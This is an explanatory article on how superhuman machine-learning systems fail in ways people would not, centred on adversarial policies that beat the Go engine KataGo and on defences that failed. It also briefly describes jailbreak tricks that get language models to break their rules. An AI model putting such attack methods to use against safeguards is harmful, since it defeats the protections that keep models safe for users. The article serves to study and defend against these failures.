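# Alien Failure Modes of Superhuman Machine Learning Systems and How Humans Detect Them

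## How machine errors differ from human errors

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human professional. Most amateur players can defeat this opponent, which was trained specifically to beat KataGo.

KataGo was built using machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. Some learned systems now outperform people at demanding tasks but still make mistakes that would be baffling in a person of comparable ability.

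A system is superhuman when it does better than people on a stated measure of average performance. The comparison group matters, since KataGo beats the best Go professionals while other systems beat only typical members of the public. The term applies to one task at a time and doesn't describe worst-case performance. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, a guide from an American research organisation, makes the same point about image recognition, where programs can beat people at naming common objects and yet be fooled by tricks that would not fool a person.

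An alien failure is an error that a person who had shown the same skill would almost never make. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe one such error as "not merely wrong; it's alien". They asked leading AI models to write an app for practising chess endgames. The models produced hundreds of lines of competent code but usually filled the app with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would have checked that the app did its job.

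Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how badly it does on the inputs it handles worst. A system that errs on one input in ten thousand has an excellent average, but anyone who finds a bad input can make the system fail every time by reusing it. The average can mislead even without an attacker. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, describes users who get a correct answer to one question and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. A high average is of limited use to people who cannot tell where a model is reliable.

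### What a test score guarantees

Most of the strongest learned systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In an image classifier, for example, a photograph goes in as a list of brightness values and a label such as "cow" comes out. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the first labels are random too. Each training step shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and changes each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the outputs are mostly right, but nobody has written down the rule the network now follows or can simply read it off the numbers.

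Developers therefore judge the network by a test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) explains that they usually split their examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then come from the same source in the same proportions, which statisticians call the same distribution. An error rate of 1% means that the network gets about 1% of the inputs from that source wrong. If a different source produced only those inputs, the error rate would be 100%, and developers could not have predicted this from the test score.

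In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network passed a test on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules would have passed the original test: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would pick shape without thinking, but nothing in the training pictures favored that rule over the other two.

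According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a short rule that fits the training data has a good average-case guarantee as long as new inputs come from the same distribution. On other inputs it may fail, because the shortest rule that fits may depend on a quirk of the training examples. For example, if a learner has to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, but sees only two such strings in training, memorising those two can be a shorter rule than counting.

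Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. The glossary in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classes data as out-of-distribution if they were collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. By that definition, almost every system in daily use faces some shift. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

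### Why people catch each other's mistakes

People also make mistakes often, and societies have built routines for dealing with them. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that these routines work because human error is regular in four ways.

Human errors tend to occur at the edge of what a person knows. Most people would make mistakes in calculus but few would when adding two prices, so a supervisor can check the hard parts of the work and skim the rest. Errors also cluster by topic, so someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. This is why an auditor who finds a bad entry reads the neighbouring ones, and why a teacher can use a short exam to judge what a student learned in a whole course. Fatigue and distraction raise the error rate at times a manager can foresee, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. People also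 often admit when they don't know something. Someone who gets calculus wrong is likely to answer "I don't know" to a question about it, and the question then goes to someone else before any harm is done.

According to Schneier and Sanders, language models, the programs behind chatbots, make mistakes at seemingly random times, and their mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects than people's are. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and its answers sound equally confident in both cases. A firm that has seen a model analyse profits competently still cannot be sure the model won't make a basic error about what money is. Schneier and Sanders conclude that such errors require new safeguards.

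### The contrast in newer models

Their essay dates from January 2025, and models have changed a lot since. Later measurements bear out some of it and correct the rest.

Models seem to make errors on different kinds of questions than people do, and these errors are not random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 recent models on simple questions about text and images. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on questions about pictures (84%), while the models did best on the mathematical questions (98%) and worst on the pictures (83%). Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so what was easy for people tended to be hard for models. The researchers wrote every question to trip up some model, and the people and the models answered different sets, so only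 the order of the categories is comparable. That order still suggests that a supervisor who checks a model's hard sums but not its counts of objects in a photograph will miss the errors it is more likely to make.

The evidence on whether machine errors cluster is mixed. The wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined were concentrated in one type, with about 73% coming from misread images. Yet when they gave a model four close variants of one question, failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the question groups with any failures had exactly one. Three right answers from a model are therefore weaker evidence that it will get the fourth right than they would be from a student. Errors do cluster on longer tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed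 28.7% of its rounds, compared with the 13.8% expected if its errors on the separate checks were independent. The agents tended either to misunderstand a task entirely or to get it right.

Machines do not tire, but they still fail more often on longer tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so at *p* = 0.99 a hundred-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. Mineault and colleagues estimate that models since GPT-4 have done somewhat better than this formula implies on long tasks but still fall far short of humans. They attribute the gap to the human habit of noticing when things are going wrong and changing course.

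*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering systems from six laboratories and asked each to rate its confidence on a scale to 100. In 72% of the wrong answers, the stated confidence was 80 or higher. No model declined to answer, although the scoring gave them no reason to. Models can do better when they are allowed to skip questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a calibrated measure of confidence in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predicted both its errors and the questions it skipped. Models therefore seem to have some information about when they are likely to be wrong, but their answers do not reliably convey it. The rate of hedging also varies by manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues found hedging in 39% of wrong answers from Anthropic's models and 7% of those from OpenAI's.

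### Where machines err like people

Schneier and Sanders themselves offer some evidence against a sharp contrast between machine and human errors. Rewording a question can change a model's answer drastically, but pollsters have long known that wording sways people too. Models favour familiar place names such as "America", perhaps for the same reason that people favour whatever comes to mind first. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules are also used to con people, such as posing as someone else, though others would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters.

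Models respond to the wording of questions only partly as people do. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, gave survey questions to nine models, all now old. They varied the questions in ways that affect people's answers and in ways that do not, such as adding typing errors. Every model shifted its answers in response to changes that do not affect people's. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English tend towards "no", whereas people in surveys tend to agree.

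Animals and people can also learn the wrong lesson. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish fine shades of colour in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. Students who memorise a textbook can do very well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the material.

On some tasks, people and models have trouble with the same items. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 puzzles about finding the most likely explanation. People were right 48.7% of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models solved. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that human and machine errors were broadly similar but differed in detail.

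People and models seem to share fewer errors in perception than in reasoning, though the experiments differ too much for a firm ranking. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared errors on distorted photographs and found that people agreed with one another in their mistakes more than any model agreed with them. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), a study of physical events on video, a clip's difficulty for people explained about 14% of the variation in its difficulty for models. Such differences can be useful because people and models can correct each other's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found people and a model about equally accurate (62.5% and 65.3%) but on different items, so always picking the correct answer when the two differed would beat either alone by more than ten percentage points.

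### A test for alien failures

To judge whether a machine's error is alien, it is more useful to ask whether a person with the same demonstrated skill would make it than to ask how odd it looks. Beginners at Go often lose large groups of stones, so losing a group is alien only in a player that has otherwise shown mastery. A slip in a very long calculation is not alien, because skilled people make such slips too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) uses a similar standard when it calls a Go program "human robust" if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.

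The test needs some judgement because it depends on knowing what skilled people do. For tasks that nobody can do by hand, the fair comparison is with a specialist who knows the rules that any right answer must obey. The test also covers Potemkin understanding, in which a model correctly answers questions that would show a person understood a concept, then misapplies the concept in ways no person would.

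How strange an error is, how often it occurs, and whether someone can provoke it are separate questions. A pilot who misreads an instrument once in a career makes a rare but human error. Miscounting the mugs in a clear photograph is strange for a system that solves hard mathematics, however often it happens. Optical illusions provoke mistakes in nearly everyone who looks at them, but these are familiar human errors. KataGo's blunder is strange and does little to hurt its results against ordinary opponents, but it appears in almost every game against an opponent trained to provoke it.

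Ordinary testing measures how often errors occur, but not whether a human reviewer would think to look for them. Even an error that is rare in ordinary use is dangerous once somebody can provoke it at will. Adversarial search deliberately looks for inputs on which a system fails, often using a second program. Adversarial training adds examples of known attacks to a system's training so that it learns to resist them.

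## Go engines: how a weak opponent beats a superhuman player

Go is convenient for adversarial search because anyone can download the engine KataGo, have another program play it a million times, and see who won each game. Wang and colleagues used roughly this method to find a weakness simple enough for a good amateur to exploit without a computer.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can never fill both at once. Much of the skill is in judging which groups are safe, because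 losing a large one usually loses the game.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones plus the empty points that only its stones border. White gets a few extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them if play went on, and remove them. Programs can't make such an agreement, so the usual computer rules count nearly every stone left on the board as alive.

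### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes in a board position and has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, with higher probabilities for more promising moves. The value head estimates the chance of winning.

Before each move, KataGo also runs a tree search. Starting from the current position, the search steps from move to move until it reaches a position it has not examined yet, and the network evaluates that position. Each position examined counts as one visit. At KataGo's own turns, the search steps to the move *c* with the largest value of

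*V*(*c*) + *α* · *P*(*c*) · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*))

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimate for the positions already examined after *c*, and *P*(*c*) is the policy head's probability for *c*. *N* is the number of positions examined from this point in the tree onwards, *n*(*c*) is the number of those that come after *c*, and *α* is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The right-hand term favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried. At the opponent's turns, the search uses a mirror-image formula to pick the replies that look worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the most visited move.

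Search makes KataGo much stronger, but every estimate in the search tree comes from the same network. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, more search may only repeat the error.

KataGo learned through self-play, in which a program plays games against copies of itself. Training adjusts the policy head to match the moves the search ranked highest and the value head to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. As Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) explain in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because both players are always at the same level. But the network only learns about positions that its own play tends to produce.

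Without search, the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked plays like a weak professional. They estimate that it overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits per move and is rated more than 600 points above the top human at 512. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They got these figures by chaining together results between different programs and people, which assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C.

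A match in July 2026 gives a more direct measure. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and he still lost the first game badly.

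### Training an opponent to beat one player

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that uses only legal moves and is trained to make one particular opponent fail. Adam Gleave and five co-authors studied such policies in 2020 in simulated robot contests. The opponents were not superhuman, and a policy could often win by provoking small changes in how its opponent moved.

Around the same time as the KataGo work, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. The opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did no search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. Nobody has tested that copy against human players, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate that its strength was between that of a top-300 professional and slightly better than any human.

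Their own project began with a board position that one of them had made by hand. Black can always win from it by connecting any two black groups that White threatens to separate, a rule that a beginner could apply. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. But no real game would produce such a position, so the team wanted an opponent that could reach winning positions from an empty board.

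The victim was the program under attack, and the adversary was the program being trained to beat it. The adversary could feed any position into the victim's network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has that much access. The victim did not learn from its defeats, which is also true of most software after release.

The adversary started as a small network with random weights and 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. It learned from games against its victim, KataGo, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. Unlike in self-play, they trained the network only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

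They also changed the search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own network, which makes sense when the program plays a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find lines of play that a good player would easily refute but KataGo would not.

To save time, the adversary's search took each reply straight from the victim's policy head, as if the victim did no search of its own. Running the victim's whole search at each of its turns in the tree would have been more faithful, but with 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, it could take nearly 2.5 million evaluations for a single move. The faster version underestimates a victim that searches, but it worked well enough.

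An adversary that starts out playing randomly would lose every game to KataGo and learn little about winning, so the team used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish snapshots of the network from throughout its training. The adversary started against an old, weaker snapshot and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. Once it could beat the newest snapshot playing without search, the team gradually raised the victim's visits.

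Wang and colleagues tracked how much compute the adversary used and checked whether it could beat anyone else, because a high win rate alone would not have shown that KataGo had a weakness. Someone could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, an AI graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

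The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It also leaves a few stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could capture them, and then passes. KataGo passes as well, which ends the game. Humans would score KataGo as far ahead, but the computer rules count the stray stones as alive. The large empty areas around them therefore border both colours and count for neither player, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

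In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's own value head predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can make these predictions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because these games looked so different from its training.

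Gleave and colleagues recount that some Go players doubted this was a real flaw, because KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing by the rules most common in its training and that they had switched off its options for more human-like play. Still, the objection may explain why the flaw lasted for years, since players who couldn't use it to win an ordinary game against KataGo had no reason to look for it.

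The attack also stops working once KataGo searches enough. An early version of the paper, presented at a 2022 workshop as *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported that the adversary won more than half its games against a nearly superhuman KataGo. The team later repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches and found that the adversary could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

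They then wrote a patch that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not possibly lose. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program, which was about as strong as before in normal play. But the patch created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who isn't allowed to pass may have to move first. A separate adversary that the team trained against the patched program learned to set up such standoffs.

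### The cyclic attack

The team repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, with a curriculum that ended at 131,072 visits per move. Early in training, the adversary beat weak snapshots of KataGo with no strategy the team's Go expert could identify. Later it lured KataGo into building huge groups with few liberties, which worked only when KataGo did not search. About halfway through, it settled on what is now called the cyclic attack, in which it leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. It began to beat KataGo with strong search consistently only near the end of training.

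The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in every test below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | unpatched | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | unpatched | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on high-end home hardware. The last two rows are based on few games, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a program expected to beat everyone clearly lost most of those games.

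Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier snapshot, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The attack therefore takes much less computing than building a rival to KataGo, though still more than most hobbyists have.

As the table suggests, more search helps KataGo but does not solve the problem. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. KataGo's fatal mistake came about eight moves before the capture on average when it used ten million visits, and about six when it searched less. In five positions from games it had lost at a million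 visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

The adversary won far less often against a very early, weaker snapshot of KataGo than against the newest one. According to the expert, the early snapshot did not seem to detect the trap. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. As KataGo improved, it stopped making these moves and lost some accidental protection.

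### One game from start to finish

The team published a commentary on a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened poorly, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. A human playing against the adversary would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board. A strong player would consider the group dead. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores moves there.

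At move 74, the adversary began to use its "dead" stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the upper left, which had linked up into a ring. The adversary's white stones now lay both inside the ring and around it.

KataGo could have saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, at any point before move 189. The saving moves were straightforward, and the expert thought that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found them, but KataGo played elsewhere. The adversary's move 189 made escape impossible, though the game continued for another 109 moves.

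KataGo's confidence that it will win gives almost no warning in such games. It typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then KataGo's position has usually been lost for several moves. The adversary's estimates are more cautious and change more slowly.

### Why a ring misleads the network

Wu has proposed an explanation, most fully in a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer, information about a point on the board travels only to adjacent points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to use some kind of relay. At each stone, it adds the adjacent liberties to the count arriving from one side and passes the total to the other side.

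This way of counting works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because every count eventually reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the counts go round and add the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might look as if it had twelve or eighteen, which would normally be enough to keep a group out of danger.

A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, and that is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt appear in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play put almost no pressure on the network to learn the correct method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and cause no trouble.

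According to the post, this could not be the full explanation, since KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring. When Wu edited misjudged positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared. Wu thought the explanation was more than 70% likely to be broadly right.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a gap in the other. The score, the fate of each group and the best moves were practically the same in both, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. They then compared the network's internal activity on the two positions, layer by layer.

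The clearest difference appeared at layer 26, which has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels differed over the entire board, which did not happen in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when the team compared the network with a later version that KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions. The difference disappeared in a control pair in which neither position had an unbroken ring.

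The control makes it unlikely that these channels react to just any small change on the board. It is less clear whether they cause the mistake. The retrained network begins to diverge from the old one at around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues say layer 26 may only be where an earlier error shows most strongly. They did not work out what the channels compute, so Wu's account of the counting remains a hypothesis.

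### Why the adversary is not a better Go player

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to *Human games*, the team's page of game records. Wang beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

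Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. If the adversary had won by playing stronger Go, it would have beaten the novices easily, so it must be exploiting something particular to KataGo. One weakness in this evidence is that the adversary's search treated its human opponents as if they were KataGo, and so predicted their moves badly. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

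This circle, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, goes against what some theory had suggested. Researchers have proved that idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Others have argued that in real games such as Go, these circles become rarer as players get stronger. But real self-play covers only a tiny part of the game. It probably missed this flaw because both copies of KataGo misjudged rings in the same way, so neither learned to attack them.

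### How people learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without help from a computer. On the same server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available there. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

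Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a head start of nine stones, far more than Shin's two in 2026. With nine stones, a top professional would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine then beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, each at 100,000 visits per move.

The player first builds a small group inside the program's area and lets the program surround it. The player then puts a loose ring of stones around the surrounding group so that it cannot connect to the rest of the board. Next, the player fills that group's liberties one by one while the program, which evaluates the group as safe, plays elsewhere. The player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

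Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn, as quoted in TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, but he is a strong player. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares this level to that of an international master in chess. A beginner who can beat the adversary would probably still lose to KataGo, because keeping the trap closed and holding enough territory takes skill.

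A person's ability to repeat the attack also rules out the possibility that the adversary had merely found a freak sequence of moves, or an arrangement of stones that means nothing to people. The idea is general enough that Pelrine adapted it to programs the adversary never trained against.

The adversary itself transferred less well. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), a program built by Facebook researchers. It had not trained against either program, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than theirs. These rates are low but surprising for such a weak player. A member of the team pointed out on the forum that someone who scored 3.5% against the world's best human would rank in the world's top 250.

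Despite the low rates, the other programs also have trouble with rings. Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an exploit on a program that anyone can download, then use it against a private one.

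Enthusiasts and professionals had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse games for about three years before the paper, and as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited either weakness. People knew about some other blind spots in Go programs. Many programs misread ladders, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early, and Wu had added a hand-written routine to KataGo to deal with them. Wang and colleagues had not heard of the problem with rings until their adversary found it, and nobody knew that a player could cause it at will.

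Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal this weakness. According to Wu, a notable ring comes up only every few years in top professional play, and few strong players would choose to fall so far behind while building one. Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, now says the way to beat the strongest programs is to play dumb. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* reported Ke's view that he would have won that match if he had known the trick. Nobody has tried it on AlphaGo, but the similar programs that Wu and the team examined all had trouble with rings.

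## Go engines: why three defences failed

Tseng and colleagues, a team that included Wang, Gleave and Pelrine, tested three defences against the cyclic attack and found a way to beat each one. A fix had seemed manageable once the attack was public, because people who understand the attack can easily teach a novice to stop it, and KataGo's developers could add as many cyclic positions to its training as they liked.

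### Why Go should be an easy case

Go gives a defender several advantages. KataGo's average play is far above human level, so the defender doesn't have to make up for weak play. An attacker can only pass or choose one of at most 361 points each turn, while someone attacking an image classifier can alter every pixel. Go is also a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so perfect play would leave attackers nothing to exploit. In principle, then, making an engine resist attacks doesn't conflict with making it play well, whereas in some fields training a system to resist attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. The defenders also already knew which attack they had to stop.

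### Three ways to measure robustness

No Go program plays perfectly, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three more practical standards.

Human robustness concerns blunders that people would avoid. A program is not human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments in a game chosen by an all-knowing observer, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The person gets no hindsight. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits, such as some beginners' rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can happen to spoil an attack.

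Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against a Go program without searching more than the program does. For a share of one half, this can't exceed the compute used to train the program, because a copy of the program would win half the games. Researchers can only find upper limits, since an untried attack may always need less.

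Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program overcomes an attack as it searches more. The team compared this with how quickly the program overcomes a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. All the defended networks needed a larger increase in search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat such a copy, even though the copy plays Go far better than the attackers do.

### Ring positions in KataGo's own training

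In December 2022, Wu began a defence by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other arrangements of rings, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that two months of this training had dramatically changed KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions, though some kinds seemed harder to learn.

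After this training, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the team's website. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary, this time against the new network. The adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

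The December 2023 network had received about three times as much of this special training. To look for a different kind of weakness, Tseng and colleagues took an early snapshot of the original adversary, from before it learned to use rings, and trained it against the new network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although they estimate that this network is superhuman from 64 visits. They called the method the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

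The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo adds a second stone to one that the adversary could already capture, and the adversary takes both. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would recreate an earlier position, so it has to play elsewhere. The adversary arranges the position so that capturing the two stones brings one of its own dead groups back to life.

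*Positional adversarial training* includes an annotated game of this kind. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this did no harm, and kept making similar offers. At move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, and from then on another such offer there would save its whole group. KataGo made that mistake at move 344, repeated it on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

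A person would not offer the stones. KataGo's network even has an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and without that rule the gift would gain nothing. Older networks misjudged the same positions when Wu checked them, so the flaw is probably not a side effect of the training on rings. More search does help against this attack, whose win rate falls sharply beyond about 1,000 visits.

Ring attacks also still worked. Another fine-tuned adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and the team suspects this is because Wu's training had left fewer arrangements that worked.

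In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games, and the latest cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The team then fine-tuned another adversary, which made bigger, oblong rings. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search this network needs to be superhuman.

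Pelrine learned to carry out several of these attacks without a computer's help, each time against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked when KataGo did no real search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. Pelrine guesses that KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows, which is hard for a person to arrange. The narrow ring attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and it succeeded when Pelrine's last threat against the ring was also a natural, valuable move for another reason. The big ring attack was much easier and worked on the third attempt, against 4,096 visits.

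### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's experience suggested that KataGo could learn to stop any attack it had seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried training it on a series of attacks, hoping that eventually no new ones would be left.

Training started with the undefended 2022 network. Each round trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than Wu had used, and the rest were self-play. The training slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. After nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games against the original network when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still clearly superhuman.

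Each time, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary with 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, although these opponents play poor Go. The team then trained one last adversary against the finished network for longer than usual. This adversary won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536.

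All the adversaries in the series captured rings. The rings differed in position, size and especially what they surrounded, which ranged from a very large group to a nearly minimal diamond of stones. A person who knew how to beat one adversary would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations more or less separately.

These adversaries had all been trained in step with KataGo, so the team also trained two others that had access only to the finished network. One of them started from the same early snapshot as the gift adversary but still learned to use rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits. The team named it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move.

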